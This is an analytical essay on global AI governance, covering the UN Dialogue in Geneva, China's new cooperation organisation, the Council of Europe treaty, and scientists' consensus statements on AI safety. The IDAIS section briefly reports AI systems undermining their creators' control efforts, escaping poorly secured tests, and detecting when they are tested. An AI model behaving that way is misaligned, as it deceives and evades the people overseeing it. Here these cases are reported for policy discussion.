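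Other evidence makes the finding about governments more believable. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars compare the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The joint statement by the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The scholars found that access to the technology was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments, which fits the turn towards shared benefits at the Paris and New Delhi summits.

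Governments alone will agree on the priorities in 2027. If they and other groups do want different things, capacity-building is more likely to top the list than it would be if every group had a vote. Some people would welcome that result, since it would at least reflect what poorer countries asked for, and they have had little say in AI governance until now.

### A summary without negotiators

The Geneva meeting produced an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September 2026 without negotiating the text with governments. In a negotiated UN text, diplomats argue over each paragraph and any determined government can hold up a sentence, which is how 55 paragraphs came into dispute in the 2025 internet review. In a co-chairs' summary, the two ambassadors can record a disagreement, or an idea from a charity that several governments dislike, without asking permission. However, no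 government has agreed to any of the summary's contents.

The co-chairs kept their main findings largely uncontentious despite this freedom. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces these findings, which describe "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development if countries build their own capacity, the need to close the gaps between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation because "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". Probably no delegation would object to the last of these, and accepting it would probably not require any of them to act differently.

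Thirty-two civil society organisations had tried to influence both the meeting and the summary by writing to the co-chairs in April. Their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked for at least half of the session time for non-governmental participants, in a format that let them and governments answer each other. It also asked for a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, who might also help draft the summary. The most useful request was probably for published reports "explaining how contributions were addressed", because officials would have to read a proposal to explain why they left it out.

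Five coalitions assessed the Dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, while the co-chairs were still writing. They praised the co-chairs' "careful stewardship" and called the Dialogue an important start. But they found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented, and that chances for governments and others to engage directly "remained limited". For 2027, they want the UN to confirm to speakers that they are on the list, stop changing panels less than two weeks beforehand, and help people from poorer countries get visas. They also want a way to contribute for people who came to Geneva but did not get to speak.

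The coalitions had also wanted the summary to call for red lines, meaning bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and on systems that meaningfully enhance chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They wanted a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing AI, too. Neither is among the four areas of convergence. Governments were far from agreement on red lines, so this doesn't prove that the co-chairs ignored the coalitions, but it is hard to know without a report on how the UN handled contributions.

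Aneja and Gupta, of the Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, make two broader criticisms. They credit the organisers with asking participants how the Dialogue should work, but think senior officials still largely set the terms, and they want formal ways for evidence from communities to shape the priorities. They also object that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. Both criticisms are fair, but it would be difficult to address them together. Governments could open the Geneva meeting so widely because it made no decisions. If the Dialogue could bind companies or states, governments would have much stronger reasons to control who took part, as the history of the Internet Governance Forum suggests.

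The organisers defend Geneva mainly on the grounds that it includes countries missing from earlier forums. In the press release carried by IT-Online, they said that the Dialogue "gives every government an equal seat", and that developing countries would take part with full standing and "not as observers". Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the other co-chair, recalled the Secretary-General telling them that not long ago more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs. By that standard, 163 delegations is a considerable achievement. López also pointed to a new partnerships hub, where governments and other groups can list their existing projects. None of this really answers the coalitions, because giving a government a seat does not include the people it ignores.

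### The United States, in the room but not at the front

American officials neither blocked the Dialogue nor gave it much support. The resolution passed without a vote, so the United States did not formally oppose it. The United States was willing to vote alone, though. It cast the only vote against a different text at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

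Accounts of the United States' part in the Geneva Dialogue differ. Aneja and Gupta write of "the absence of the United States", then soften this to a decision to stay "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report more precisely that the United States took part "at the working level" and that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States had a seat, but it did not send anyone senior enough to suggest that it cared about the result.

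The United States put its energy into smaller groups. In June the State Department held the second summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, and 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement on AI and growth. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined the initiative at that summit, a few days before a Salvadoran ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue and a Costa Rican minister co-led its safety theme. Governments evidently do not feel that they have to choose between the two. The main American developers also had other ways to reach governments. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta met the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, over a working lunch in France in June, which probably made a few minutes of speaking time in Geneva seem less important to them.

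American reluctance limits what the UN can achieve. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Any common understanding that the American government rejects will not include the country where most frontier development takes place.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

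Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In Shanghai in July 2026, around the time of China's annual World AI Conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably also be in Shanghai.

Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for deeper cooperation between countries on innovation. At the launch, China offered itself as a partner that would help others build their own capability and narrow the "intelligence gap", in contrast to an exclusive club. In this description, governments both give and receive the help, and scientists, companies and civil society are not mentioned as having a seat or a share in decisions. As its founders describe it, the organisation is clearly a form of multilateral governance.

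Non-state groups attended the conference in Shanghai, which several Chinese ministries organised with the city government. Officials had announced more than 1,400 guests and over 140 forums. But the host chooses the guests at a conference, and attending a trade and policy conference is different from having a seat in the organisation that governments launched alongside it.

The critics cited by Tanner and colleagues took part in a private discussion that Brookings, an American think tank, held under a rule of anonymity. They noted that the organisation had few high-level signatories, mainly from large emerging economies, with no Western members and few African ones. They called it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The small number of signatories is not very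 damaging by itself, since the organisation has 29 and the Bletchley declaration was endorsed by 28 countries. The shortage of African members is a better criticism, because an organisation that exists to help countries with little AI capability should appeal to the continent that has the least.

Some participants also worried that the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. This would be unpromising for charities and universities, because both initiatives are arrangements between states, each built around one powerful sponsor.

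### Who drafted the European treaty

Unlike the UN or China, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced a treaty with obligations. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. A committee of government representatives negotiated it, with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Civil society organisations, companies and academics could join the committee as observers. They attended its plenary meetings, saw the drafts it considered, spoke and sent written comments, but had no vote.

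In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a smaller group, open only to states that might join the treaty. Observers kept their seats and slots in the plenary, where the group would bring back its text, but they could no longer be present while governments worked out the wording. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported that the United States, itself only an observer at the Council of Europe, had asked for the change because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to people who did not represent governments.

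There is a reasonable argument for closed drafting. A negotiator may want to test a concession before deciding whether to make it, and will be less willing to do so if a campaign group can publish the offer the same evening. Without some privacy, governments might just read fixed positions to each other, or settle everything informally outside the meeting. But closed drafting also deprives outsiders of their best means of finding out who is responsible for a weak clause.

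That disadvantage mattered in this case because the biggest dispute was over private companies. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may choose either to apply the convention's obligations or to take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Civil society organisations knew enough to campaign against giving states this kind of choice while the talks were still going on, but being shut out of the room made it harder for them to establish which governments they needed to persuade. It is doubtful that their presence would have changed the text, since a state that wanted the option could have insisted on it in front of observers.

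Outsiders regain some access after the convention is adopted. The conference of the parties can hold public hearings on how states are carrying it out, which give outsiders a chance to be heard but no vote. The treaty also kept some standing with the people excluded from its drafting. In their report on Geneva, the five civil society coalitions urged governments to converge on shared human rights frameworks, citing the Council of Europe's convention as one example.

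### Why only governments decide

The practice in all three bodies rests on the argument that an agreement about AI is useful only if somebody can make developers obey it. Governments can do this because, unlike charities, they can pass laws, send inspectors and close markets. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, gave the example of Grok, an AI app that allowed people to make fake nude pictures of women and girls. She said that India made clear the app could not operate in its market with that feature, and that the company soon disabled it.

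The argument is also about accountability. If a minister agrees to a bad rule, voters can remove the government, a parliament can refuse to ratify the rule and a court may strike it down. A charity director who helped to write the rule faces none of these checks. A further, practical difficulty is that more than 1,000 organisations came to Geneva, and nobody has a fair way to decide which of them should vote on behalf of the rest.

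These are good reasons for governments to keep the final say over what binds them, but weaker reasons for them to draft agreements alone. At the International Labour Organization, trade unionists vote on treaties, but states lose no sovereignty because each can still refuse to join. The AI bodies have not copied this arrangement, partly because they lack organised constituencies to supply the delegates.

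The claim about accountability is also somewhat overstated. Many of the governments in Geneva do not face competitive elections. Even where elections are free, few voters will hear how their ambassador handled a paragraph on AI, so they cannot hold their government accountable for it. If accountability is the reason for leaving decisions to governments, people outside government must be able to see what governments do. That favours letting observers attend without speaking, or at least publishing each government's position, over the arrangement the Council of Europe's committee chose.

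Most governments also have limited power to bind AI companies. India could threaten to close a very large market to a developer in California, but a small state could not, so its equal seat at the UN gives it a voice in the discussion and very little influence over the companies. Such governments may gain more from the alliance with outside researchers and campaigners that the Dialogue makes possible than from sole control of the text. According to a Global Network Initiative report, participants at a civil society event during the Geneva week complained that UN forums had yet to move "from symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities, a complaint that quite a few governments could also make about their own position.

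### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the General Assembly's president appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Unlike their predecessors, they have to get governments to agree on something. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, argues that the inclusiveness that gives the process its legitimacy also makes agreement harder, and that the easiest solution is a text too general for anyone to object to.

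The co-chairs have little time, because their common understandings are supposed to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the Dialogue and the scientific panel continue. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. That reading is slightly pessimistic, since the resolution calls for annual meetings, but governments have so far fixed the settings only for 2026 and 2027.

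Civil society groups have asked the new co-chairs to consult people at the Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi, roughly halfway between the two Dialogues. In resolution 79/325, governments required the co-chairs to take other groups' contributions into account, but did not settle whether those groups may attend the intergovernmental consultations. The closest precedent, the internet review of December 2025, gives them little reason to expect access.

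## Consensus statements written by scientists

Scientists can hold their own meeting, agree on a text and publish it without waiting for governments to include them. The resulting consensus statement is not binding, but it may impress a minister who cannot judge claims about AI without help and sees that famous researchers from rival countries agree on them. How much weight the minister should give the statement depends partly on how the researchers reached agreement.

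### How a consensus statement is made

The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, now hosts the dialogues. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation to reduce AI risks (Safe AI Forum, *Our mission*). The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a research organisation, and became independent in late 2024 (FAR.AI, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*).

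The organisers choose the participants, not all of whom are scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 31 signatories for the 2024 meeting in Venice, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Four of the 31 worked for the Safe AI Forum, and another was president of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that helped to host the meeting. Organisers are entitled to sign a text they helped to bring about, but their signatures are not evidence that anyone outside the group supports it.

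In Beijing and Venice, participants spent the first day on discussions that became the basis of the statement, and presented it to officials or other policymakers on the second. Thirty people could hardly write a detailed text in that time without a prepared draft, but IDAIS does not name the drafters. The wording may have changed after the Venice meeting. In the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories call for research funds that eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. In the archived text of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they ask only for "a significant fraction". Gardels probably had the earlier version, in which case somebody persuaded the group to drop the figure.

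Signatories speak for themselves. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed statements in Venice and Shanghai, but his signatures did not commit Anthropic to anything. The statements print each signatory's employer, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the listed universities and companies for supporters.

Foundations pay for at least part of the work. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. There is no evidence that either funder influenced the wording. But Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI, so the money came from people who already took those risks seriously. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to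 fund or attend such a meeting.

### From Ditchley Park to London

Nineteen people signed the first statement at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the text CHAI published as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories said governments have a responsibility to prevent the worst outcomes and "rein in reckless competition", and called for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI. They also warned that even systems that behave as intended could disempower existing institutions.

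The second group, in Beijing in March 2024, was much more specific. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 24 signatories proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
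- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The line on deception protects the others, because a system that can fool its testers can hide any other dangerous ability. Three of the lines, on copying, cyberattacks and deception, prohibit an ability even if the system never uses it. This is a demanding standard, and developers have not met it. Two meetings later, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists stated that some existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". By autumn 2026, after AI models had broken out of poorly secured tests and compromised outside systems, it was also hard to argue that every model complied with the line on cyberattacks. Nobody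 faced a penalty for crossing a red line, because governments had never adopted the lines.

The three statements from Beijing to Shanghai divide the work between governments, developers and scientists in similar ways.

| Meeting | Governments | Developers | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Register the most powerful models and training runs; make market access depend on meeting global standards | Show that models will not cross red lines; spend at least a third of research budgets on safety | Turn the red lines into tests; build an international research network |
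| Venice, September 2024 | Set up national authorities and an international body; plan for emergencies | Prove that models are safe before deployment; accept independent audits | Agree on risks and red lines; find ways to verify what developers and states claim |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require safety assurance; agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate | Test models rigorously and monitor them after release | Develop systems that are safe by design |

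None of these columns lists a task for civil society organisations or the public. The Beijing signatories wanted AI's benefits to reach people widely and "multilateral institutions" to govern its development "inclusively", but they did not describe how anyone outside governments, companies and science would take part.

The participants have had good access to people in power, especially in China. They met senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and IDAIS reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. This is the organisers' own account, and the officials may only have been polite. The scientists could inform and advise in those meetings, which is more than most civil society groups could do, but they had no decision-making power.

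The fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, was about the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The series began with a range of dangers that included misinformation and terrorism, and has therefore moved towards one kind.

### The Venice proposals

The Venice statement is the most complete plan in the series. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good", economists' term for something that benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. If one country prevents an AI catastrophe, other countries are safer too, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The signatories wanted states to cooperate on safety and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

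Their plan starts with preparation for emergencies. Each state would create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents at home, and these authorities would draw up a global contingency plan together. An international body would coordinate them and ensure that every state adopted minimum measures: registration of models, disclosure of information about them, and "tripwires" (warning signs, agreed in advance, that would trigger a response). The signatories thought states should do this regardless of how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive.

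The safety assurance framework puts the burden of proof on developers. Scientists and governments would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. States "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

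This is a strict requirement. The same signatories wrote that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model, and that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control very advanced AI. If they were right, no developer could have produced a convincing safety case for such a system in 2024, and the framework would in effect have banned systems above the thresholds until that science existed. Many of the signatories would probably have accepted that result, but a government that signed up to "safety assurance" might not have realised that it could amount to a ban.

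The last part of the plan is research on ways to verify safety claims without exposing trade secrets or security information. The methods could include audits, software records of how a developer trained a model, and mechanisms built into AI chips. States would use them first to check developers and later, perhaps, to check each other. Governments, philanthropists, companies and experts would pay for the research through global funds, so that it did not depend on one sponsor.

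Verification is essential because the scientists had in mind restricting market access as a penalty. If a country let its companies train powerful models without registering them, other countries could close their markets to those companies until the government adopted the common standards. In Beijing, the scientists had wanted an international audit to determine whether each country's rules were good enough. In Venice, they mentioned denying market access only as an example of a penalty states might use. Either way, governments would need a trusted way to find out who was complying, or they would accuse each other of using safety as a cover for protecting their own industries.

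The threat would work only if the participating markets were large enough to matter to developers, so its success would depend heavily on whether the United States, China and the EU joined. A government that excluded a foreign model would also prevent its own hospitals and businesses from using it. The idea could still work, since countries already refuse imports that fail safety rules, but a small state would find it much harder than a large one to refuse a leading AI model.

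Governments have made uneven progress on these proposals. In its summary of a March 2026 interview with Safe AI Forum researcher Saad Siddiqui, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) describes verification as a key issue but reports that binding regulation of companies has slowed and enthusiasm for safety summits has declined. Researchers can work on verification without much help from a legislature, but the other two proposals need governments to act.

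In October 2026, an open letter from around 400 scientists in 34 countries proposed a narrower version of the emergency plan. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a registry of serious incidents. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks. Six large technology companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

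### Singapore and the narrower question

The Singapore Consensus starts with what safety researchers should work on, a question that is easier to agree on. The government of Singapore hosted the first meeting in April 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a Singaporean account, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries took part. The aim, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, was to identify areas of technical research "broadly agreed to be valuable".

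A second meeting followed in May 2026, and the new edition appeared in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), whose third lead writer was Oskar Galeev, describes itself as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". It also discloses more than IDAIS does about how it was written. The writers circulated a draft to a steering committee and all the participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Staff from a Singaporean government agency helped coordinate the writing, alongside two non-profits.

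The same scientists have helped to lead both efforts. All four founders of IDAIS sit on Singapore's 14-member steering committee, and at least eight of the committee's members have signed an IDAIS statement. The list of contributors is far more varied, and includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Officials from the EU's AI Office, an Indian ministry and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also contributed, as did ControlAI, which campaigned against the Paris declaration, and Urvashi Aneja, a critic of how the UN ran its dialogue in Geneva.

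Changing the question from restrictions to research probably explains much of the difference. A company that would fight a ban on deploying its next model can still support research on how to test that model. Casper and Mindermann call such topics "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing to sell aircraft. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has signed three of the IDAIS statements, made a similar point about nuclear power to Euronews (2025), saying that governments do not want an accident even in a rival country.

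Adding an item to a research agenda is also easier than adding one to a set of rules. If one expert cares most about biological weapons and another about chatbots that encourage suicide, the writers can include both and let funders choose between them. Contributing to a document also shows less agreement with it than signing it does. The writers looked for points of "broad consensus", so a contributor may well disagree with some of the text. The long list of contributors is good evidence that the agenda is reasonable, but weaker evidence that they would all put the same research first.

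In Beijing, scientists wanted governments to forbid AI systems from crossing five red lines. In Singapore, scientists instead made "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control a research priority. A developer can support that research without accepting any particular limit.

The 2025 edition divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which covers preparing for failures and misuse that the other measures do not prevent, citing a growing number of incidents, including cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes. It also puts more emphasis on models that can detect when they are being tested, and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent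 no more access than it needs and making sure that a person can interrupt it.

The new edition separates research from policy less clearly than before. A section for policymakers sorts the research into seven areas, including child safety, mental health and the automation of AI development. The edition notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers. This is a mild policy position, since the edition does not propose any particular law or penalty. If it had, it is doubtful that so many companies and governments would have stayed on the list.

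### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on international red lines, with strong means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, seeking broad support.

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call. They include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People "of significant standing or achievement" may apply through an online form, and the organisers review each signature before publishing it. Most signatories therefore did not help write the call, which makes it an open letter. Scientists are prominent on the list, as are politicians, writers and the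 actor Stephen Fry.

The call has broad support partly because it does not endorse any specific red line. The organisers give examples, from handing control of nuclear weapons to AI to using AI for mass surveillance, but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. People worried about surveillance and people worried about extinction can therefore both sign. The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was even less specific. Its single sentence says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short text like this can show that experts share a concern, but governments still have to decide how to address it.

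The organisers defend red lines as the "lowest common denominator" for states, since even rivals want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. Governments have moved more slowly than the campaign hoped, and by late September 2026 an enforceable treaty by the end of December was out of reach. On 24 September, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), two of the three organisers and another non-profit were still asking governments to open negotiations. They welcomed a statement that week from more than 27 heads of state and government calling for AI to remain under human control. They also chose a more definite first target, asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, until it is safe.

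### Should the experts' proposals guide policy?

Many of these statements depend on an argument that their supporters rarely set out in full. Gardels comes close to it in writing that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology "from the inside" can counter the companies and governments now racing to develop AI. Step by step, the argument from expertise is roughly this:

1. Whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe depends mainly on technical facts about how the systems behave.
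2. The scientists who sign these statements understand those facts better than ministers, officials or voters.
3. The people who understand a danger best should guide policy on it.
4. Therefore these scientists' proposals should guide policy on AI safety.

Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He credits the conferences with influencing several nuclear treaties, and they shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Ministers today cannot tell on their own whether an AI model is hiding its abilities during a test, just as ministers in 1957 could not have worked out the effects of fallout without physicists. But the Cold War treaties also depended on governments wanting them for their own reasons, so they do not show that scientific agreement was enough.

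The step from knowledge to guidance is the weakest. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund accepted that some people may know better than others what a government ought to do, but denied that this gives them any right to rule. He called inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that a neighbour should stop smoking, but this does not entitle the doctor to take away the neighbour's cigarettes. In Estlund's view, political power needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He also thought that experts might share an unnoticed bias, which could do more harm than their knowledge did good.

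If "guide policy" means only that governments should listen to the scientists and give reasons when they disagree, Estlund's objection does not apply, because the scientists are not asking to rule. They publish a text, and governments are free to ignore it, as they mostly have. This reply works for most of what the signatories ask, but perhaps not for the Venice proposal that independent experts approve a safety case before a developer may continue, because those experts would have a binding veto.

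Even that veto can be legitimate if the experts' power has a source other than their knowledge. Many countries let specialists decide whether a company may sell a new medicine. They have this power because a legislature gave it to them, and the legislature can take it back. A national AI regulator could work the same way. An international body would be harder to justify to people whose governments had never joined it, or who cannot vote their government out. Estlund's point also applies to AI companies, because knowing how to build a powerful system does not give a company the authority to expose everyone else to its risks.

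Another criticism is that the signatories may not represent the field. The organisers of the dialogues invite people who are likely to find the subject important, and six people, including Bengio, Russell and Yao, signed all of the first four statements. Open letters list only those who agree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign the October 2026 letter, and Reuters reports that he thinks recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. The figure of 400 signatories does not indicate how many researchers agree with LeCun, because nobody counted those who read the letter and declined to sign. A survey of a random sample of researchers would be better evidence of what the field believes.

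Several signatories run or work for AI companies, so not all of them are disinterested. The Beijing group asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would bring a lot of money to a field where many of its signatories work. They may have chosen the field because they thought it needed more money, but a government should still ask someone else to check the figure.

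Supporters can reply that the dialogues are unusual because Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a detailed text while their governments were competing over the same technology, not because of how many people signed. The researchers' shared interest in safety research does not explain why they would accept strict limits on AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed a statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development. These signatories also chose to sign, and some firms might welcome a slowdown that bound their competitors too. But the statement makes it difficult to dismiss worry about AI development as something only outsiders or academics feel. None of this establishes that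 most experts support the Venice plan, and the signatories would do better not to imply that they speak for science as a whole.

Safety policy always involves value choices, which is a further problem for the claim that the risks are mainly technical. Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a certain model would slightly raise the chance of a deadly pandemic and greatly speed up the search for new medicines. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and whether people who might never receive the medicines should have to bear it. Putting the burden of proof on developers is also a value choice, because it will delay some harmless models to stop some dangerous ones, and people can reasonably disagree about how many delays are worth it.

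Scientists also disagree about what safety should cover. The Elders, a group of former leaders, published a declaration calling for a wider idea of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects. It mentions surveillance, discrimination and the water that data centres use in dry regions. Its signatories include Bengio, Russell and the AI scholar Kate Crawford. Bengio and Russell had signed much narrower texts at the dialogues, so what a person signs evidently depends partly on the topic of the meeting and who else is involved. Liang Zheng, a Chinese policy scholar quoted in Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, drew attention to the growing gap in capability between countries. His concern is closer to the priority that Tanner and colleagues report for governments in the UN's consultation than to anything in the Venice statement.

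One answer is that some values need little debate. Almost nobody wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon, so if scientists establish that a model would help, there is little need for a public vote on whether to stop it. This argument supports the goal, but it is weaker for deciding which harms to accept in pursuing it, such as delayed medicines or companies going out of business. Scientists could separate their predictions from their recommendations more clearly by first stating what they think will happen and how sure they are. Governments have asked the experts who write scientific assessments for advice in roughly this form. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence took another approach. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, its more than 1,000 signatories would end their proposed ban only with both broad scientific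 agreement that it was safe to do so and strong public support.

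## Keeping scientific advice independent of governments and companies

Governments usually commission scientific assessments of AI, which gives ministers more reason to read them than a statement that scientists wrote on their own initiative. Commissioning them also gives governments a chance to influence the findings, and the companies that build AI systems have reasons to try to influence the findings too.

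An assessment has *credibility* if its experts used good methods, weighed the evidence fairly and were free to report results that governments or companies disliked. It has *legitimacy* if governments accept the body that produced it as their own. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments look for a body that responds to their priorities, represents different kinds of countries and understands the politics of policymaking. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

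Making scientific advice more independent of governments can make it more credible but also easier for them to dismiss. Suppose a group of experts finds that AI models from one country are unusually easy to misuse. If that country's government can edit the finding, it is more likely to accept the report, but readers will wonder what the experts originally wrote. If the government has no say, the finding is more credible, but ministers can dismiss it as the work of foreigners they never chose.

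The two qualities do not always conflict. Recruiting experts from more countries can bring in evidence that a narrower group would miss, and it gives more governments a reason to trust the result. Publishing the experts' financial interests probably helps with both. They conflict most over who controls the text, which three assessment bodies have settled in different ways.

### Three ways to write an assessment

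| | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; governments choose the leaders | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers; the chair appoints the writers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them |
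| Who writes | Scientists | Experts working under the chair | The members, with help from UN drafting staff |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The chair | The members |
| How disagreement appears | Standard terms for how confident the authors are in each finding | Advisers' objections, in footnotes or an appendix | A general disclaimer; a member may record a dissent at the end |
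| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | One year, with short briefs in between |

The IPCC, which assesses climate science, gives governments the most power. They help set its questions and review its drafts, though scientists write the reports and remain responsible for the conclusions. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Line-by-line approval allows the government of an oil-exporting country to argue for a weaker sentence. But a government that has agreed to every line cannot easily deny later that it accepted the findings, and no other design gives that assurance.

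Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The IPCC's pace would also be a serious problem for AI. The UN panel on AI cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times in a six-year cycle, and governments would be debating the wording of findings about systems no longer in use. However, a long cycle gives outside experts time to review drafts thoroughly, and a faster body has to give up some of that review.

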